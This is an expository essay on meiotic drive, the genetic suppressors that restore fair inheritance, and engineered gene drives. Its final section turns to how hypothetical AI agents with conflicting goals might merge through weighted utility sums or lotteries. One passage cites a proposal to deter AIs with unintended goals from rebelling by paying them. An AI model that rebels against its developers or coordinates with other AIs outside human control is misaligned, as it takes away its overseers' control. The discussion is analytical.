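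That is true of the harm, but the conflict over the killing remains. SD gains a larger share of the sperm by killing rival sperm, while unlinked genes gain from stopping it. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, SD males with an allele that stops the killing left more than twice as many offspring as those without it. Scott and West's results are therefore good evidence that minorities rarely control an organism's traits for long, but only indirect support for the idea that the parliament keeps meiosis fair.

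### When unlinked genes would gain from an unfair draw

Eshel assumed that a modifier biases sperm and eggs in the same way. Úbeda and Haig point out that no known driver on an ordinary chromosome does this, and they show that his conclusion fails without that assumption.

Suppose Aa heterozygotes leave 10 offspring and both kinds of homozygote leave 8. If two heterozygotes mate and meiosis is fair, half of their offspring are homozygotes. If A gets into 60% of both sperm and eggs, 52% are homozygotes (0.6² + 0.4²), so the bias does harm. But if A gets into 60% of sperm and 40% of eggs, only 48% are homozygotes. In the extreme case, all sperm carry A and all eggs carry a, and every offspring is one of the fitter heterozygotes. Genes on other chromosomes would do better under this completely unfair system than under Mendel's.

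Úbeda and Haig call the extreme case all-and-none segregation. In their model, selection on unlinked genes can move a population from Mendelian inheritance to this state, and no further unlinked modifier can then displace it. At least 57 species of flowering plants in seven genera inherit their chromosomes this way. In some evening primroses, one set of chromosomes goes into all of the eggs and the other into all of the pollen.

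The system is rare for several possible reasons. If it makes no difference which parent an allele came from, a modifier has to bias sperm and eggs in opposite directions at once. Even then it gains little at first, because its benefit depends on its few unusual eggs meeting its few unusual sperm. A chromosome set that never passes through sperm can also accumulate mutations that harm male fertility, and one that never passes through eggs can accumulate mutations that harm female fertility. Úbeda and Haig conclude that biologists don't yet fully understand what keeps inheritance fair in most organisms.

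Their exception limits what Leigh's argument can show. Selection on unlinked genes favours whatever raises the organism's output. A fair draw usually does that, or at least a harmful driver usually lowers output, but fairness is a side effect, and sometimes a fair draw doesn't raise output.

### A parliament that never votes

A suppressor is a single mutation at a single locus, and it spreads because its copies do better than the alternative at that locus. It would spread just as fast if no other unlinked gene could suppress anything. This is unlike Leigh's metaphor of a parliament, whose members would recognize a common enemy and outvote it.

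The size of the majority matters instead because a larger majority has more places where a suppressor can arise. In Scott and West's formula, this shortens the wait for a suppressor, and in Veller's calculation it raises the odds that the successful suppressor is unlinked. The majority is more like a search party than a legislature, since adding people makes a find more likely but the find still depends on one person.

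Scott and West define the cabal and the commonwealth separately for each trait, so a gene can belong to different sides in different disputes. A gene on the X chromosome may gain from a skewed sex ratio and still lose from a driver on chromosome 2. The two sides also don't simply divide into linked and unlinked genes, since Veller's most successful suppressors sit beside the driver's locus, on the chromosomes that the driver shuts out.

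A parliament can also pass a law before anyone breaks it, whereas a suppressor of a particular driver has no advantage until that driver is present. In Veller's formula the advantage is proportional to the square of the driver's frequency, so it is very small while the driver is rare. The need for a suppressor also doesn't make the right mutation more likely. In Hamilton's example, a fully driving Y chromosome wipes out a population within about 15 generations. All the other genes would benefit from preventing this, but that would not help if no suppressor happened to exist.

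General defences are a partial exception. If drivers keep appearing in different parts of the genome, selection can favour changes that hinder drive of any kind, such as more crossing over or a different mechanism of meiosis. These changes still spread because of drivers that have already appeared.

### Bell's alternative

Graham Bell suggested that ratios look fair because the drivers on each pair of chromosomes are evenly matched. If he was right, suppression is mostly unnecessary to explain them, and a fair ratio is no evidence that other genes have suppressed a driver.

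Crosses between separate populations can't alone show whether a driver had reached fixation or been suppressed. A fixed driver would show its bias against chromosomes from a population that had never had it. A suppressed driver would also show its bias once the cross separated it from its suppressor. The two explanations predict different results if someone changes one part of the genome at a time.

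| Change, made within a single population | If the drivers are evenly matched | If other genes suppress the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the driver from one chromosome of a pair | The stripped chromosome gets into fewer than half of the gametes | The split stays even |
| Remove genes on other chromosomes, one at a time | The split stays even | Removing the suppressor makes the split uneven |

The first experiment has happened naturally at least once, when some strains of the fungus *Podospora anserina* lost the *Spok2* driver. Spores without it die in crosses with strains that have it, so Bell's mechanism is real. The second experiment has also worked. In the Winters system of *Drosophila simulans*, sons and daughters are equally common only because of a suppressor on another chromosome. Presgraves and colleagues count three hidden male drive systems in that species.

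Bell's stronger claim, that drivers of this kind saturate most genomes, has another problem. A balance between poison-and-antidote drivers tends not to last, because mutants that make only the antidote can spread. Once the poison has gone, the antidote is useless and can decay too. Presgraves and colleagues write that past episodes of drive can leave genomes littered with defunct sequences.

The suggestion is more plausible for centromeres. In mice, the centromeres that get into more than half of the eggs are larger and bind more of the proteins that connect chromosomes to the machinery of cell division. If both members of a pair have equally strong centromeres, the draw is fair, which is very close to what Bell described. A mutation that weakened one of them would put it at an immediate disadvantage, so selection would maintain the tie. Presgraves and colleagues report that centromeres and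 the proteins that bind them are among the fastest-evolving parts of genomes, as one would expect if this contest kept restarting. Suppression could equally explain the rapid change in the proteins, since a protein that binds less strongly to an enlarged centromere would reduce the centromere's advantage.

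## Suppression in nature and drivers that escape it

By 2018 biologists had identified the genes behind only four suppressors, and all four resembled the drivers they act on. A copy of a driver can mutate into a suppressor more easily than an unrelated gene can, because it already matches the driver's sequence or makes the antidote to its poison.

### Silencing a driver with its own sequence

Researchers found one of these suppressors before they found its driver. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, males with two broken copies of a gene called *Nmy* father mostly daughters. Tao, Masly and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I*, traced the effect to this gene, which is on a non-sex chromosome. Fisher's argument about sex ratios implies that a gene there gains from preventing an excess of daughters, so the team inferred that a gene on the X chromosome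 must be causing the excess.

Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*, then found that gene. They happened to have an X chromosome that gave a normal sex ratio even in males without a working *Nmy*. They let it exchange pieces with an X that did skew the ratio and tested which of the resulting chromosomes still had the effect. This narrowed the search to about 21,000 DNA letters, in which the two original chromosomes differed only by a stretch of 105 letters missing from the harmless one. The intact gene, *Dox*, is the driver. It ruins developing sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so about 80% of a male's offspring are daughters.

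*D. simulans* males in which neither *Dox* nor *Nmy* works make normal sperm and have offspring with a normal sex ratio. As far as these experiments could detect, males of this species need *Nmy* only because of *Dox*.

*Nmy* arose when a cell copied RNA from *Dox* back into DNA and the copy landed on another chromosome. It contains two almost identical stretches of 345 letters that run in opposite directions, so its RNA folds into a hairpin. Enzymes that cells also use against viruses cut the hairpin into pieces about 21 letters long, and the cell uses these pieces to find and destroy any matching RNA, including that of *Dox*. A male with one working copy of *Nmy* therefore makes equal numbers of working X and Y sperm. *Nmy* also protects the half of his sperm that don't inherit it.

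Biologists call this pair of genes, together with an unidentified target on the Y chromosome, the Winters system. Presgraves and colleagues report five *Dox*-like genes in *D. simulans* and twelve in each of its two closest relatives, *D. mauritiana* and *D. sechellia*. More distant relatives have none, so the genes have multiplied within about 250,000 years. Each of the three species also has two hairpin genes on its ordinary chromosomes, and their sequences suggest that they silence different subsets of the *Dox*-like genes.

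The second hairpin gene in *D. simulans* is *Tmy* ("too much yin"). *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs* (2023) reports the effects of disabling the two silencers separately. Males without *Nmy* had too few sons, and males without *Tmy* were sterile. The pattern suggests repeated rounds in which a new copy of the driver escaped silencing and a new silencer then evolved to suppress it. But most *Dox*-like genes have been identified only from their sequences, so there may be far fewer working drivers than copies.

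Maize may have evolved the same mechanism independently. A cluster of genes encodes KINDR, one of the motor proteins that pull the Ab10 chromosome towards the egg. Some ordinary chromosomes carry six broken copies of the *Kindr* gene, partly in reverse orientation, and these produce small RNAs that may silence the working genes.

Suppressors can spread quickly. Over about two decades, another *D. simulans* driver, the Paris X chromosome, spread from southeast Africa to islands in the Indian Ocean and north as far as Egypt. It soon became common in the populations it reached, causing a shortage of males. Suppressors on the Y and on the non-sex chromosomes then spread within years and restored the sex ratio.

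Suppressors can also be common where the driver is rare. Chang and colleagues tested an SD chromosome from Madison, Wisconsin, against inbred strains of *D. melanogaster* that descend from a single wild population. Only two of 90 strains had a *Responder* block short enough to make them immune, so SD should have destroyed nearly all the rival sperm in most crosses, as it does in flies without suppressors. Instead, its share of the offspring varied widely between strains. To separate suppressors on the X chromosome from those elsewhere, the team made each cross twice, giving the sons either the strain's own X or an X known to carry no suppressors. The results show that SD's low frequency in the wild doesn't depend on most flies having immune targets.

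Suppression can be partial. In *Suppression of sex-ratio drive in Drosophila subobscura*, Lyth, Gill and colleagues (2025) found partial suppression of a sperm-killing X chromosome in wild flies.

### A suppressor that also drives

Fission yeast has a family of genes called *wtf*. López Hernández and Zanders (2018), in *Veni, vidi, vici*, count 25 of them in the standard laboratory strain, 23 of which are on the smallest of its three chromosomes. Some make a poison and an antidote, and others make only a protein that resembles the antidote.

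*A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* (Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders, 2018) showed that *wtf13*, a member of the family, is a strong driver. When only one of two paired chromosomes carried *wtf13*, 97% of the surviving spores inherited it. Of the 58 spore sacs stained with a dye that enters dead cells, 86% contained two living spores and two dead ones.

They then looked for a gene in the family that might protect against *wtf13*. The standard version of *wtf18* did not, but some of their laboratory stocks carried a different version, *wtf18-2*, whose final section is identical to that of *wtf13*. It had arisen during a routine cross, probably when the cell copied a piece of *wtf13* into *wtf18*. *wtf18-2* makes no poison, but its protein is an antidote to *wtf13*'s poison. When the team put the two genes at the same place on opposite members of a chromosome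 pair, so that every spore inherited one or the other, fertility returned to normal and each gene went to half of the spores.

That experiment can't show whether *wtf18-2* protects spores that don't inherit it. To find out, the team made yeast with both genes on one chromosome and neither on its partner. The recombination fraction between the two loci is 0.28, so some spores inherit both genes, some neither and some only one. Spores with both genes were eight times as common as spores with neither, so *wtf18-2* did not protect every spore from dying. Of the 406 survivors, 73.4% carried *wtf18-2* and 72.7% carried *wtf13*.

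The near tie is what one would expect. If r is the recombination fraction, a fraction (1 − r)/2 of the spores inherit neither gene. If they all die, (1 + r)/2 survive. Each gene was in half of the original spores, and none of those died, so its share of the survivors is

(1/2) ÷ ((1 + r)/2) = 1/(1 + r)

With r at 0.28 this is 78%. The observed shares are a little lower because some unprotected spores survive.

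The next table compares *wtf18-2* with a suppressor that protects every spore, as *Nmy* protects every sperm. It assumes that the driver and the suppressor are unlinked, that the organism is heterozygous at both loci, and that the poison kills every unprotected spore. The figures are average numbers of surviving copies from one meiosis, which makes four spores.

| | No suppressor | Protects only the spores that inherit it | Protects every spore |
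|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving spores | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Copies of the driver | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Copies of the driver's rival | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Copies of the suppressor | – | 2 | 2 |
| Copies of the suppressor's rival | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Copies of an allele at a third, unlinked locus | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

A suppressor that protects every spore has no advantage over its rival allele within the organism, so it can spread only because its carriers leave more spores than other organisms do. A suppressor like *wtf18-2* has a smaller version of that advantage, but it also leaves twice as many copies as its rival from the same meiosis, which makes it a driver whose poison comes from another gene.

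Bravo Núñez and colleagues call this selfish suppression and contrast it with *Nmy*. It is a problem for the idea that the parliament of genes polices meiosis impartially. An allele at a third locus would do best if every spore survived, but *wtf18-2* gains most when the *wtf13* poison keeps killing spores that lack *wtf18-2*. It would lose this advantage if *wtf13* disappeared.

If *wtf18-2* went to fixation, every spore would have the antidote and *wtf13* would be transmitted fairly. So selection can restore fair inheritance through an allele that benefits from unfair transmission as it spreads, and nobody could tell from the final ratios which kind of suppressor had restored it.

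Antidotes in this family are also easy to evade. Changing a single position in the *wtf18-2* protein stopped it from protecting spores. Deleting one short repeat from *wtf13* produced a new driver, which the standard *wtf18* could suppress even though it can't suppress the original *wtf13*. López Hernández and Zanders describe two natural *wtf* drivers, *cw9* and *cw27*, and neither antidote works against the other driver's poison. Yeast heterozygous for both loses most of its spores.

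It is unclear how much of this happens in the wild. Genetic studies suggest that different strains of fission yeast rarely mate, and a *wtf* gene can drive only when they do. *wtf18-2* comes from a laboratory. The standard strain has twelve intact *wtf* genes that seem to make only an antidote and four that could be complete drivers, which suggests that antidote-only genes have done well, but researchers have tested only a few of them against a driver.

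### Crossing over as a general defence

*Nmy* and *wtf18-2* each suppress a particular driver or its close relatives. Crossing over can hinder many kinds of driver because it separates a driver from the linked genes that help it.

A linked gene that strengthens a driver is likely to be passed on with it, so selection can favour such helpers. Tao and colleagues found one for *Dox* elsewhere on the X chromosome. In males without a working *Nmy*, an X with both *Dox* and the helper gave about 80% daughters, an X with only *Dox* gave 66%, and an X with only the helper gave 51%. A crossover between the two therefore removes roughly half of the bias. Genetic experiments also indicate that SD has several linked helpers. Edvalson and colleagues note that nobody has identified any of them at the molecular level, because inversions prevent the crossovers that geneticists use to locate genes.

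Haig and Grafen argued in 1991 that genes elsewhere in the genome can benefit from breaking up a driver. Suppose an unlinked allele increases crossing over between a killer gene and the resistant target beside it. More killers then end up in suicide combinations, on chromosomes with a sensitive target. The unlinked allele gets no larger share of the gametes, but its copies are less often passed on with a complete driver, so fewer of them end up in organisms that suffer from having two copies of the driver.

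An inversion can lock the killer and its target together before crossovers do much to separate them. *Games in tetrads* (2010), by the biologist David Haig, describes this as a race between inversions and crossovers. Drivers in maize, fruit flies, mice and the fungus *Neurospora* all have inversions, so crossovers have failed as a defence many times. We can't count their successes, because a driver that crossovers broke up early would have left little trace.

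Experiments support the claim that separating a driver's parts weakens or destroys it. The clearest case is the SD chromosomes that lost their inversions and, with them, their advantage. But the idea that drivers are one reason organisms have as much crossing over as they do is largely untested. Crossing over has other uses, such as holding chromosome pairs together until they separate. In the fruit fly species that carries SD, males have no crossing over, even though SD drives only in males.

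Other features of meiosis may have evolved as general defences. In some species, the cell's machinery attaches all along each chromosome instead of at a single centromere, so no single centromere can pull its chromosome into the egg. Presgraves and colleagues suggest that this could be a response to drive. Tao and colleagues suggest something similar about the shutdown of sex-chromosome genes during sperm production. Both ideas are plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

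### Games among the products of one meiosis

A driver might also attack another spore because of its position, without being able to detect which allele it carries. For instance, an allele D that attacks its sister spore hits its rival d only if a crossover has delayed their separation until the second division. Haig and Grafen argued that this uncertainty protects organisms.

*Games in tetrads* works out the odds. Let F be the probability that the alleles separate at the second division. If there are n crossovers between the locus and the centromere, then

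F = 2/3 × [1 − (−1/2)ⁿ]

F is 0 with no crossovers, 1 with exactly one, 1/2 with two and 3/4 with three, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of crossovers grows. If a spore carries D, its sister also carries it with probability 1 − F. Each of the two spores from the other side of the first division, which Haig calls cousins, carries it with probability F/2.

When F is 2/3, each of the other three spores has a 1/3 chance of carrying the other copy of D, so a spore's position gives no information about whether it carries D. Haig implied in 1993 that d is safest when F is 1/2, but concluded in 2010 that 2/3 is safer. At 1/2, the sister carries D half the time and each cousin a quarter of the time, so a driver that attacked a cousin would usually hit d.

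In one of Haig's games, each spore interacts with its sister. Two sisters that both carry D harm each other and lose 1 unit of fitness each, and two sisters that both carry d lose nothing. If one carries D and the other d, the D spore gains s and the d spore loses t. Let s and t both be 1, so that D takes exactly what d loses. A rare D then averages

F − (1 − F) = 2F − 1

and spreads if F is above 1/2. As D becomes common, more of its copies are in DD organisms, where every D spore has a D sister. The two alleles do equally well when D's frequency is 2 − 1/F, which is 1/2 when F is 2/3 and 3/4 when F is 0.8.

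Haig found that an unlinked allele spreads if it changes the pattern of crossovers so that D and d more often separate at the second division, even though this helps D harm its rival. When sister spores carry different alleles, D's gain cancels d's loss, so an unlinked gene loses nothing on average. When the sisters match, the two D spores harm each other, and the four spores lose an average of 1/2 each.

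In this example, a rise in F from 2/3 to 0.8 would increase D's frequency from 1/2 to 3/4 and the average loss per spore from 1/3 to 0.6. Each increase in F benefits the allele that causes it but leaves the population worse off. If the same driver attacked cousins instead of sisters, selection would push F down. Depending on the driver's position on the chromosome, either change in F could mean more or less crossing over. So Haig's games are no general reason to expect that selection on unlinked genes will hide the rival allele from attack.

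Biologists have tested very little of this. Haig expects plants that build a cell wall after the first division to be more vulnerable to such drivers, because the wall leaves better clues about which spores are sisters, but he notes that there is no evidence yet. The fungus *Neurospora tetrasperma* puts two nuclei from opposite sides of the first division into each spore. Alleles that separated at that division end up together, so a killer allele would have trouble destroying the other allele without destroying itself. Haig reports Turner and Perkins's 1991 proposal that this packaging evolved to neutralize some forms of drive, but it could have evolved for other reasons.

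### An old driver that nobody has seen suppressed

The Sex-Ratio chromosome (SR) of *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, the X driver that reaches a frequency of about 30% near the border between the United States and Mexico, is the hardest case for the view that the rest of the genome will suppress drivers. *Mitotic exchange in female germline stem cells* (Koury, 2022) reports that males with SR pass on the X and the Y in a ratio of 99 to 1. Females pass SR to half of their eggs, as they would any other X.

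SR has three inversions, which hold together a block of about 26 million DNA letters, a fifth of the genome. Crossovers between the inversions occur at a rate of about 0.0012 per female meiosis. That would be enough to separate the three within a few thousand generations if selection did not favour keeping them together, but in wild populations they are almost always found together. The two older inversions contain genes that can cause weak distortion on their own. The youngest can't cause distortion alone, but it contains at least one gene that SR needs for its full strength.

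Selection would strongly favor a suppressor. If 30% of males carry SR and father as many young as other males, about 65% of newborns are female, so the average son leaves 1.86 times as many offspring as the average daughter. If a daughter counts as 1, the offspring of an SR male with only daughters have an average value of 1, and a suppressor that restored an even sex ratio would raise it to 1.43. Females and males without SR gain nothing from suppression, so an unlinked suppressor's advantage averaged over all carriers would be about 5%. By Haldane's approximation, about one such mutation in ten would escape early loss.

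*Ancient gene drives* puts typical populations of this fly in the hundreds of thousands, with much movement between them. Suppose that changing one particular DNA letter would suppress SR. In fruit flies, such a change typically happens about once in a billion copies per generation, so a population of 300,000 would produce a successful suppressor about once in 17,000 generations, or every few thousand years. It is therefore not surprising that biologists have seen no suppression in the 80 years they have watched SR.

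SR's age is harder to explain. Madgwick and Wolf attribute an age of more than a million years to SD, but the study they cite is about X-linked genes in *D. pseudoobscura*, so the figure probably applies to SR. Over a million years, a suppressor that needed only a single-letter change in DNA should have succeeded hundreds of times. Either no such simple change can stop SR, or the SR that exists today is much younger than the inversions it carries.

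Ridges, Bladen and colleagues (2026), in *Drive, suppression and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome*, reconstructed the evolutionary history of the SR chromosome and concluded that its complicated structure is probably the result of successive rounds of drive, suppression and escape. Their strongest evidence is that some flies still carry suppressors that work against an ancestral version of SR but not against the current one. Such suppressors are hard to explain unless the older version was once common enough to select for them. The helper gene in the youngest inversion also fits this history, since a suppressed driver would benefit from a linked gene that restored its strength.

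On this account, SR is unsuppressed today because it escaped and no new suppressor has appeared yet. The 2025 preprint of the study describes the arms race as surprisingly slow and attributes the delay to mutational limits, since few mutations can suppress the current version. The preprint also says the lack of resistance is temporary, while the published paper says only that it "may" be. The more cautious wording is justified because old suppressors are good evidence of an earlier escape but don't show that another suppressor will arise.

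Presgraves and colleagues report that, as with SR, surveys have failed to find established suppressors of the t-haplotype in mice, and that nobody knows why some drivers readily provoke suppressors and others don't.

Madgwick and Wolf propose that how easily a driver can be suppressed depends on when it acts. They model a suppressor that works only inside cells that carry it. If the driver makes its poison before meiosis, the suppressor is always in the same cell as the driver and can protect all the gametes, so selection always favours the suppressor. If the driver acts after the cells have separated, a suppressor that shuts it down completely also stops the antidote, and poison from neighbouring cells kills the suppressor's own gametes. In that case, only a suppressor that blocks the poison and spares the antidote can spread. In their model, the drivers that best resist suppression act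 between the two cells that the first division produces, before the second division.

The known cases give mixed support to the idea that drivers acting before meiosis are easier to suppress. The Paris driver makes its killing protein before meiosis and was suppressed within years, as the model predicts. But driving genes on the t-haplotype are also active before meiosis, which by the model's definition should make it easy to suppress. Madgwick and Wolf classify it as a driver that acts after meiosis, because the bridges between developing sperm connect cells with different combinations of genes. They acknowledge that for most old drivers the available experiments can't establish when they act.

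### Resistance to drivers built in the laboratory

Engineered drivers often meet resistance much sooner, because they can create resistant alleles themselves. The most common design uses CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. In a heterozygote's reproductive cells, the driver cuts the partner chromosome at the site matching its own location. The cell usually repairs the cut by copying from the intact chromosome, which includes the driver, so nearly all gametes carry it.

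Sometimes the cell joins the cut ends instead, adding or losing a few DNA letters. The CRISPR tool no longer recognizes the altered sequence, so that chromosome is immune to further cutting. If the target gene still works, the resistant allele also avoids the harm that the driver does.

In 2017, Andrew Hammond and colleagues tracked a driver in caged malaria mosquitoes that disrupted a gene females need for fertility. The driver spread from half of the mosquitoes to about three quarters in four generations, then declined as the experiment continued to 25 generations. Small mutations at the site where the driver cuts DNA had spread in its place. They blocked further cutting and restored the gene's function, and they increased at the rate expected if selection favoured them.

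This resistance arises at the driver's own locus, on the chromosomes that the driver attacks, so it has little to do with a parliament of genes. According to Veller's calculations, a new suppressor has its greatest advantage there. The usual shortage of mutations doesn't apply, because each failed copying attempt is another chance for a resistant allele to appear.

Designers have responded by choosing targets that can't easily change. The driver that wiped out the mosquitoes in all four of Simoni and colleagues' cages cuts a sequence in *doublesex*, a gene that controls sexual development. The sequence hardly varies among malaria mosquitoes, and most changes to it leave females sterile, so a mutation that blocks the cutting usually brings no benefit. But a wild population of many millions would produce far more mutations at the target, including some too rare to appear in a cage.

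## Lotteries over goals when AI agents merge

Fair meiosis arose without any agreement among alleles, whereas AI agents with conflicting goals would have to set up a lottery deliberately. Each agent would agree only if it expected to do better that way than by fighting, trading or merging on other terms.

### Why agents might merge

War is risky and does damage, including to what the two sides are fighting over, so rational states should be able to find a settlement that they all prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon called it the central puzzle that wars happen anyway.

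In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) models two sides, A and B, in dispute over territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the war destroys a fraction d of its value. A therefore expects p(1 − d) from war and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Together they expect only 1 − d, so some peaceful divisions leave both better off. If the two are equally strong and war would destroy 30% of the value, each expects 0.35 from fighting and would get 0.5 from an even split.

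Fearon thought this reasoning could fail when nobody can divide the prize. Powell disagrees and argues that because fighting is costly, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to war. For example, they could draw lots with the same odds that a war would have given them, and the winner would get the prize undamaged. Powell thinks the real obstacle is that the sides may be unable to commit to the result.

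Trade is another way to avoid a war, but it has drawbacks. In *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) started from the choice two companies face between trading and merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each has information the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds others, since the managers and staff of a large company partly pursue their own interests.

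Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without that drawback by building a third AI that tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, then handing over all their information and assets to it. They would need to check only once, during construction, that it will pursue the agreed function. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, and inferred that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. The scheme requires an AI to isolate its goals and pass them on, which nobody yet knows how to do with the neural networks behind current systems.

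### The weighted sum

Dai's weighted average has a well-known justification in economics. Besides the impartial observer theorem, Harsanyi had a second argument for adding up utilities, which he set out in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi 1955). Economists call it the social aggregation theorem. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give its three assumptions. Each individual ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the group. The group also respects unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle: if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group, and if some individuals prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it too. It follows that there are positive weights a₁, a₂ and so on, and a constant b, for which the group's utility function is

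W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an intuitive proof, which is short for two agents. Let W(u, v) be the group's utility for an outcome that is worth u to the first agent and v to the second, and set W(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two gambles. In one, a fair coin decides whether the agents get u and v together or both get 0. In the other, the coin decides whether the first agent gets u and the second gets 0, or the first gets 0 and the second gets v. In both gambles the first agent expects u/2 and the second expects v/2, so both agents are indifferent and the group must be too. Since the group also ranks gambles by expected utility,

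½W(u, v) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(u, 0) + ½W(0, v)

and therefore W(u, v) = W(u, 0) + W(0, v). When only the first agent has anything at stake, the group must rank gambles as that agent does, so W(u, 0) is a positive multiple of u. By the same reasoning, W(0, v) is a positive multiple of v. Their total is a weighted sum.

These conditions seem modest for a merger. Two AIs shouldn't settle for an arrangement if they both prefer another, and they would presumably want the new agent to choose rationally. Sen's objection that such utilities may not measure well-being hardly matters here, because neither AI needs them to.

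The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An agent's choices don't fix the unit of its utility, so we can double all of one AI's utilities and halve its weight without changing the weighted sum. Harsanyi later proposed choosing units that make the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that no assumption of the theorem justifies this. For merging AIs, the weights are something to bargain over.

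### Paperclips and staples

Within two months of the first post, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described a case in which the weighted sum fails. One AI gets a utility of 1 if it turns at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. They can't both succeed, and both fail if a war ruins them or if each converts half of the universe.

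A made-up example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that a merged agent would have a 0.90 chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 0.88 chance if it pursued staples, and that each AI would have a 0.30 chance of reaching its goal in a war.

| Course of action | Paperclip AI's expected utility | Staple AI's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge and pursue paperclips | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
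| Merge and pursue staples | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Merge and let a fair coin decide | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Divide the universe evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| War | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Both AIs prefer the coin to war. But an agent that maximizes the sum would prefer guaranteed paperclips to the coin, 0.90 to 0.89. The staple AI can work this out in advance. It expects a utility of 0 from the merger and 0.30 from war, so it refuses to merge.

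Adjusting the weights can't make the merged agent prefer the coin, because the expected utility of a gamble is an average of the utilities of its prizes and can't be higher than the best of them. If the paperclip AI has more than about 49.4% of the weight, the merged agent pursues paperclips, and if it has less, the agent pursues staples. At exactly the balancing weight, the agent is indifferent between paperclips, staples and the coin, and even a slight change in its prospects would break the tie.

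Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an irrational one. He suggested that standard decision theory, which economists devised for individuals, may not suit agents that represent groups.

The argument depends on the AIs knowing the odds before they merge, as Dai notes. Suppose they know that one goal is easier than the other, with success chances of 0.95 and 0.83, but each goal is equally likely to be the easier one. A merged agent that maximizes the sum will find out which goal is easier and pursue it, so before the merger each AI has a 0.475 chance of getting what it wants. If a coin chose the goal, each would have only a 0.445 chance, because the coin would pick the harder goal half the time. In this case a weighted sum is better than a lottery, as long as the AIs merge before they find out which goal is easier.

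The weighted sum also works if there is a good enough compromise. If some plan gave each AI a 0.8 chance of success, its sum would be 1.6 and the merged agent would choose it. Dai's difficulty arises when the two goals exclude each other.

### When the agents disagree about the facts

In Dai's second example, the same problem arises from differing beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each has a guess at the combination that it thinks is 90% likely to be right, but the guesses differ. Separately, each would try its own guess, because the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 0.45, expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from an attempt, and leave the safe alone. The AIs would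 foresee this and refuse to merge.

Mongin and Pivato describe a general result behind such cases. Harsanyi's theorem takes the probabilities as given and the same for everyone. If probabilities are instead each individual's own beliefs, two individuals who have different utility functions but agree on at least one choice can satisfy all the theorem's assumptions only if their beliefs are identical.

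The conflict comes from agreements like this one. A thinks an event is 60% likely, and B thinks it is 40% likely. They consider a joint venture in which A gains 20 if the event happens and loses 10 if it doesn't, while B loses 10 if it happens and gains 20 if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 8, so both favour the venture, but only because they disagree about how likely the event is. Mongin called this "spurious unanimity", and it is a good reason for a government to hesitate before acting on its citizens' unanimous wishes. Merging AIs are in a different position, since the merger happens only if both agree to it, whatever their reasons.

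A merged agent could avoid the problem by using each AI's own beliefs to calculate that AI's expected utility. In the example of the safe, it would try both combinations. Over time, such an agent gives more priority to the AI whose predictions prove more accurate, so the two AIs are in effect betting their influence over its future choices on their beliefs.

### When a draw is better than a split

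Two AIs can usually divide the resources instead of gambling for all of them. If an AI values having all the resources at 1 and having none at 0, a fair coin flip for everything is worth 0.5 to it. So the coin flip is better for an AI that values half the resources at less than 0.5.

| Value of a share x of the resources | Half for certain | Fair coin for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the share: x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
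| Diminishing returns: √x | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Increasing returns: x² | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Threshold: 1 if x is at least 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be indifferent between a lottery and a split, though a split has the practical advantage of leaving nobody with nothing. If each extra paperclip mattered less to the AI than the last, a split would be clearly better. *Risk-Averse AIs* bases a proposal for human safety on the same feature. Under that proposal, AIs that have goals their developers didn't intend, but strongly dislike risk, would prefer a likely modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion.

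The coin is better for thresholds and for indivisible goods, such as control of a single project that can follow only one of two designs. But if each AI in Dai's example needed only 40% of the universe instead of 60%, an even split would satisfy both. Even with the 60% threshold, the losing AI could keep the other 40% if it had some minor use for it.

Thresholds as sharp as Dai's are probably rare, and Dai uses them to make the example clear. Increasing returns are more plausible, for instance when pursuing a goal at all takes a large fixed amount of resources, but it is hard to say how often AIs would have such goals.

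### Drawing the weights at random

Participants in later online discussions of Dai's problem proposed keeping the weighted sum but choosing the weights at random. The AIs would bargain over a probability distribution on weights, draw once from it, and build an agent that maximizes the sum with those weights. The coin toss above is the case where all the weight goes to either paperclips or staples, with equal probability.

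A graph shows the reason for doing this. Each arrangement the AIs could reach is a point, with the paperclip AI's expected utility on one axis and the staple AI's on the other. The outer edge is the bargaining frontier, where neither AI can gain without the other losing. In Dai's example it is a straight line from (0.90, 0) to (0, 0.88), and the points between the ends are lotteries with different odds. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two utilities means sliding a straight line outwards, at a slope set by the weights, until it is about to leave the region. If the frontier is also straight, the sliding line last touches it at one end, or along its whole length if the slopes match, so maximizing the sum never singles out a point in the middle.

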